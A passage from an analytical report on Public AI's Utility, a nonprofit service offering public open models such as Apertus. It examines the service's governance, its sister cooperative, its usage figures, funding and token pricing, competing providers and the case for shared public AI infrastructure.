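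Metagov explains that it is "a small nonprofit" that focuses on open AI research, "with consideration for privacy rather than enterprise compliance frameworks", and describes the Utility as a research service. This is a fair defence of a pilot with few staff, and telling users about the gaps is better than hiding them. But the explanation fits less well with how Public AI and its suppliers promote the service. Jourdan and colleagues, for example, list public institutions and enterprises among its users.

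### The Inference Cooperative

Metagov tried a different approach in 2026 with the Inference Cooperative, which sells access to AI models through a chat site and an API and gives every paying member a vote. In October 2026 members chose their own dues, with a minimum of $5 a month, and all received the same $15 of monthly credit and the same say in governance. The cooperative expected to change its prices as usage grew and promised that members would decide how. The co-op would also choose the models.

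This is presumably the cooperative that Schneider founded. Its homepage credits Metagov but doesn't mention the Utility. The cooperative offers "publicly developed" models as one option but doesn't indicate who runs them. The cooperative and the Utility are therefore best treated as separate services with the same parent, and there is no sign that a cooperative member's vote has any effect at the Utility.

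*An inference cooperative for academic AI*, a proposal on Schneider's website for a similar body owned by universities, explains that a cooperative's members usually elect a board, which hires the managers. Users who dislike a decision can then replace the people who made it, which the Utility's users can't do. But a cooperative answers to its members, a much smaller group than the public. Someone who can't afford $5 a month can use the Utility's free chat but gets no vote at the cooperative. A government that wanted its citizens to control a national model would need something broader than the Utility or a cooperative.

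The cooperative also handles privacy differently, by letting members choose models that run in encrypted enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep even the operator from reading prompts and answers. For those conversations, members depend less on the operator's promises. Schneider recognises in his proposal that an operator that can't read conversations also can't check them for misuse. He leaves the choice between privacy and misuse checks to the institutions involved, and suggests that researchers could apply for access to anonymised data.

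## How much it is used and how it is paid for

Public AI has published very few figures on how many people use the Utility. The most specific are for its first week, in September 2025, when the Public AI newsletter reported over 15,000 users and 300 developers. Public AI didn't define "user", which could mean anyone from an account holder to a passing visitor. The developers were presumably people who had signed up for the API.

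The next figure comes from CUDO Compute, which reported 20,000 users and developers "within weeks of launch". If that covers the whole service, as seems likely, most of these people came in the first week, when Apertus was in the news. Both figures are rounded minimums, so it's hard to say how fast growth slowed.

In June 2026 Jourdan and colleagues wrote that the Utility had served "thousands of active users daily" since its launch and "thousands of concurrent users at peak". This is the most recent public figure and the only one about continuing use, but also the vaguest. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, and because the statement covers the whole period since launch, it doesn't show whether use has since fallen steeply.

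The claimed number of simultaneous users is surprisingly high. Even 2,000 people at once would be 13% of the 15,000 who came in the first week. The claim could be true, since CUDO Compute reported 1,000 simultaneous sessions and other partners were also running machines. But Jourdan and colleagues use almost the same words for the traffic the team expected before the launch, so they may have reported a forecast as actual use.

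These figures don't show how many people came back, how many tokens the Utility served, or how use was divided among the models. Tokens matter most for the budget, because one busy program can cost more to serve than hundreds of people who each ask a question or two. A breakdown by model would show whether anyone wants the Polish or Singaporean models, which matters because the team hopes to host models from many countries. The team probably has most of these numbers on an internal dashboard, which it mentioned to Swiss volunteers in November 2025.

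### What people do with it

The best-known use is a Zurich tax assistant, which a company built on the Utility's API. It answers questions about local taxes and gives links with its answers. Schlag, the technical lead of Apertus, described it in a quotation that Public AI uses to attract model partners. Schlag said that it "hallucinates very little", meaning that it seldom invents facts, and was surprised that it worked so well without further adaptation. Schlag didn't name the company or give an error rate, and as a maker of Apertus is not a neutral judge. Still, this is a sensible use for a model with weak general knowledge, because users can follow the links to check its answers.

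Liip, a Swiss digital agency, is another likely example of developer use. Its staff can put the same question to several models side by side in a private copy of Open WebUI. A screenshot shows Apertus 1.5 next to SEA-LION, under names that exactly match those in the Utility's catalogue, so Liip probably gets both models from there.

An add-on connects Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, to Apertus through the Utility. According to the usage statistics on the *AI Provider Apertus (Public AI) project page*, between one and four websites had it installed in any given week from March to August 2026, and usually two. The add-on was an early test release and Drupal counts only sites that report back, so this is weak evidence of low uptake among developers in general.

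The most substantial uses of Apertus seem to run outside the Utility. CSCS (2026) describes a translation service that the canton of Ticino runs in-house to keep sensitive government documents away from commercial providers. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs Apertus on its own equipment to prepare a daily newsletter and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Organisations like these want to control the machine as well as the model, which they can't do with a shared public service.

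This fits one purpose that Jourdan and colleagues give for the Utility, which is to let organisations try a model before they commit to hosting it themselves. If some users leave for that reason, the service has worked for them. But such use would also make the service harder to fund, since people who are only trying a model have little reason to pay.

### The 2025 funding plan

At launch, Public AI planned to cover free access with donated GPU time and advertising, and to offer paid tiers to people who needed more. It hoped governments and institutions would provide stable funding in the long run. Grants also supported the team.

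According to Public AI's website, the grants came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI; and the Center for Cultural Innovation, a Californian nonprofit that supports artists. The grants presumably paid for staff, since partners supplied the computers. Public AI doesn't give the amounts or the dates when the grants end, so an outsider can't tell how many months of work they cover.

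Donated computing is the part of the plan that clearly worked. Amazon's credits alone had a face value of about $124,000, and Intel backed the servers that the Utility began adding when the original three-month plan ended. Public AI hasn't explained the terms of Intel's support or how long it will last. In October 2026 the Utility's home page, Public AI's *Try Apertus*, still listed Amazon, Exoscale, CUDO Compute and the Swiss and Australian computing centres as partners, but it also still presented the 2025 launch of Apertus as news, so the list may be out of date.

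There is no sign that advertising ever started. Public AI wrote in September 2025 as if "advertising subsidies" already supported the service, but in February 2026 Sanders and Schneier listed advertising among the options that the Utility would explore. Advertising would probably not have raised much. If 5,000 people a day each saw five advertisements, at $5 per thousand views, the income would be about $3,750 a month, while the Zurich machines alone cost around $41,000 a month in credits. Advertising would also be hard to reconcile with the promise of a "privacy-first" service, unless the advertisers accepted untargeted advertisements.

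Public AI has not announced a government contract or a regular state subsidy, but public money supports the Utility indirectly through computing time donated by national centres in Switzerland, Germany and Australia. Public AI also invites institutions that want their models hosted to contribute computers or "funds to purchase compute". It offers them a "pilot period with free compute", which implies that someone must pay afterwards, but it publishes no price. A national laboratory paying for hosting would be the most natural source of steady income, because it would get a specific service for its money.

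### From a free API to charges per token

In September 2025, the API was free for up to 20 requests a minute for anyone who signed up directly with the Utility, according to a comment under the Hugging Face announcement by one of its writers.

In March 2026, Public AI's *Support Us* asked developers to donate $1 or more through Open Collective, a website where groups raise and manage money. This was the first charge, and donors received higher rate limits and early access to new models in return. Public AI had originally wanted to experiment with letting users earn better access by contributing data, much as volunteers write Wikipedia. Its own pages don't give a total for the donations.

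By late July 2026 the Utility billed developers by the token. Public AI doesn't say when this began, but it was probably between March and July. The March page didn't mention token billing, and in February Sanders and Schneier had described usage-based charges as a future possibility. They also wrote that developers paid a "nominal cost", which may refer to the donations.

The new system has two separate parts. The first is a limit on how many requests a developer's API key can make each minute, as Public AI's *Plans & Rate Limits* sets out:

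| Tier | Requests per minute | How a developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 100 | Automatically, with a new key |
| Plus | 200 | By donating through Open Collective |
| Pro | 300 | By arrangement with Public AI |
| Enterprise | 10,000 | By arrangement with Public AI |

The second part is the charge for tokens, which the Utility deducts from a prepaid "wallet". New accounts receive some starter credits, and developers who use them up have to add money to continue. This applies even on the Free tier, where "free" describes only the rate limit. Sending 100 requests a minute to the larger Apertus for a whole month could cost about $8,000. The donation that unlocks the Plus tier doesn't pay for any tokens. Metagov's other service, the Inference Cooperative, gives members a monthly credit in return for their dues.

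### What a request costs

The Utility charges separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Public AI listed the larger Apertus at $0.82 per million input tokens and $2.92 per million output tokens. Output usually costs more because a model can process a whole question at once but has to write its answer one token at a time.

Take an exchange with 500 tokens in the question and 500 in the answer, or nearly 400 English words each way. The question costs $0.00041 and the answer $0.00146, for a total of $0.00187. A million such exchanges would cost $1,870. The smaller models are much cheaper:

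| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | A million exchanges of 500 tokens each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | $0.82 | $2.92 | $1,870 |
| Bielik 11B | $0.40 | $0.40 | $400 |
| SEA-LION 32B | $0.25 | $0.50 | $375 |
| SEA-LION 27B | $0.20 | $0.40 | $300 |
| EuroLLM 22B | $0.10 | $0.20 | $150 |
| Apertus 8B | $0.10 | $0.20 | $150 |
| Olmo 7B | $0.10 | $0.20 | $150 |

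A model's price doesn't depend only on its size. Bielik costs more than a SEA-LION model with over twice as many parameters, and EuroLLM costs the same as models a third its size. Perhaps the machines that run them have different costs, but Public AI doesn't explain how it sets prices.

Real applications often use far more input than this example. An assistant like the one for Zurich taxes might add 5,000 tokens of official text to each question, which would raise the cost to about 0.6 cents per question, or roughly $60 for ten thousand questions a month. The thinking versions of Apertus cost the same per token but write more tokens. If the model produced 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, and the Utility billed the reasoning as output, the original exchange would cost about four times as much.

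Whether these prices cover the Utility's costs depends on how busy its machines are. One of the eight-GPU pods in Zurich cost about $19 an hour at the planned rate, and it would have to handle over 10,000 of the 500-token exchanges every hour to earn that back. All three pods together would need about 740,000 exchanges a day. If the "thousands" of daily users were 5,000 people who each asked ten questions, they would produce 50,000 exchanges a day, worth about $94 at the Utility's prices. The actual income would be lower, because most of these people would be using the chat, which brings in no money.

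This is a rough estimate with guessed inputs, but the gap is so wide that more accurate inputs probably wouldn't close it. Token billing discourages waste and could pay for extra use by developers, but it couldn't have paid for the launch cluster. The Utility can reduce the gap by turning off servers when traffic falls and moving small models to cheaper processors, as it has done, but the free chat still needs donors.

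### What is still free

The chat remained free after developers started being billed. According to Liip, people could use the 70B version of Apertus 1.5 with a free account, or the 8B version without logging in.

It is less clear whether developers now pay for access through Hugging Face. Access was free in September 2025, with a warning that this could change. If Hugging Face now treats the Utility like its other providers, developers pay the token prices there too. In September 2025, subscribers to Hugging Face's paid plan got $2 of credit a month, enough for about 1,070 of the 500-token exchanges with the larger Apertus.

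### Other ways to reach Apertus

When Apertus came out, the Utility had little competition for individual users, since Swisscom (2025) offered the model only to business customers and hackathon participants. By late 2026, individuals had several more options.

CSCS opened its own inference service in July 2026, which is probably the better choice for Swiss researchers. It keeps all data within the centre in Switzerland and doesn't record prompts or answers, according to CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service*. In November it also offered stronger open-weight models from companies such as Alibaba and Google, and CSCS recommended Apertus more for general use than for programming. But the service can't replace a public chat site, because users need an active CSCS project, which they can get through a call for proposals, a partnership or the centre's cscs2go scheme.

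In July 2026 CSCS listed an hour on one of its four-chip nodes at CHF 2.69, or about CHF 0.67 per chip. That is well under half of the roughly $2.40 per GPU-hour in the Utility's plan with Amazon, and the hardware is newer. CSCS's rate is for institutions and may not include the full cost of the supercomputer. Even so, a modest allocation from such a centre could be worth more to the Utility than a much larger cash grant spent at Amazon's list prices.

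Current AI competes more directly for the general public. This international partnership, founded at the Paris AI summit in 2025, aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. Its experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, runs on Apertus. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, Alpha Chat avoids presenting itself as a person, shows users how much time and energy they have spent, and lets them delete all their data with one click. Current AI and its partners built it in seven weeks. EPFL doesn't say whose computers run the model, so Alpha Chat could in principle be a customer of a service like the Utility. But if Current AI raises close to its target, it could easily outspend the Utility on a free public chat.

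Developers have alternatives too. Liip points them to Infomaniak, a Swiss cloud company that sells access to the larger Apertus 1.5 through its own API. The smaller model can run on a good laptop, and some people have run a compressed version with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. In 2026 the Swiss team also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for machines with limited resources.

The Utility is therefore no longer essential for Apertus. It is still one of the easiest places for the public to try the model, and Liip lists it first among six ways to do so. The stronger reason to use it now is that one account gives access to Apertus, SEA-LION, Bielik, EuroLLM and Olmo.

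### The case for a shared provider

Elkins (2025) makes the general case for services of this kind in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, a post on the Utility's website. It summarises a conference paper of the same name that Elkins wrote with Tan, Vincent and a colleague from AI Sweden. They argue that open-source AI differs from ordinary open-source software in what it costs to run. Anyone can run a free text editor at almost no cost, but a large model needs expensive computers every time someone uses it, and few organisations can afford them. They conclude that public institutions should also pay for the infrastructure that runs the models.

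One objection to the Utility is that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that these hosts can change their terms or leave the market. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they cite Alibaba, which ended free access to its programming tool Qwen Code that April. The warning is fair, but it also applies to the Utility. Its API stopped being free within a year, and Metagov's terms let it close the service whenever it likes. Public ownership or a long-term public contract might provide the stability that Tan and colleagues want, but the Utility has neither.

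The revised paper also cites the Utility as an example of how donated computers from several countries can keep public models available after release. This shouldn't count as outside support, because Tan runs the Utility, Vincent wrote the guide to its data flywheel, and AI Sweden is among the organisations whose work the Utility says it supports. The original paper came out in July 2025, before the Utility opened, so its general argument doesn't depend on how well the service has performed.

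Sharing also avoids duplicated work. Every national laboratory that wants the public to use its model needs logins, a gateway, a safety filter, billing and someone to fix things at night. One organisation can set these up once and use them for ten models. Tan told Sanders and Schneier that most countries lack the capacity or interest to build a large model with their own resources. The same is probably true of running a public service for one.

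The savings on computers are smaller. Countries that use the same model can share its servers and batch their requests together, which makes each answer cheaper. They can't do this with different models, because the servers have to read each model's parameters from memory separately. Ten lightly used national models could leave the Utility with ten sets of mostly idle machines. It would save more if countries adapted a common model such as Apertus, and Sanders and Schneier report that a coming version of SEA-LION will do so. Even then, one machine could serve several countries efficiently only if the adapted versions shared most of their parameters and the serving software supported this.
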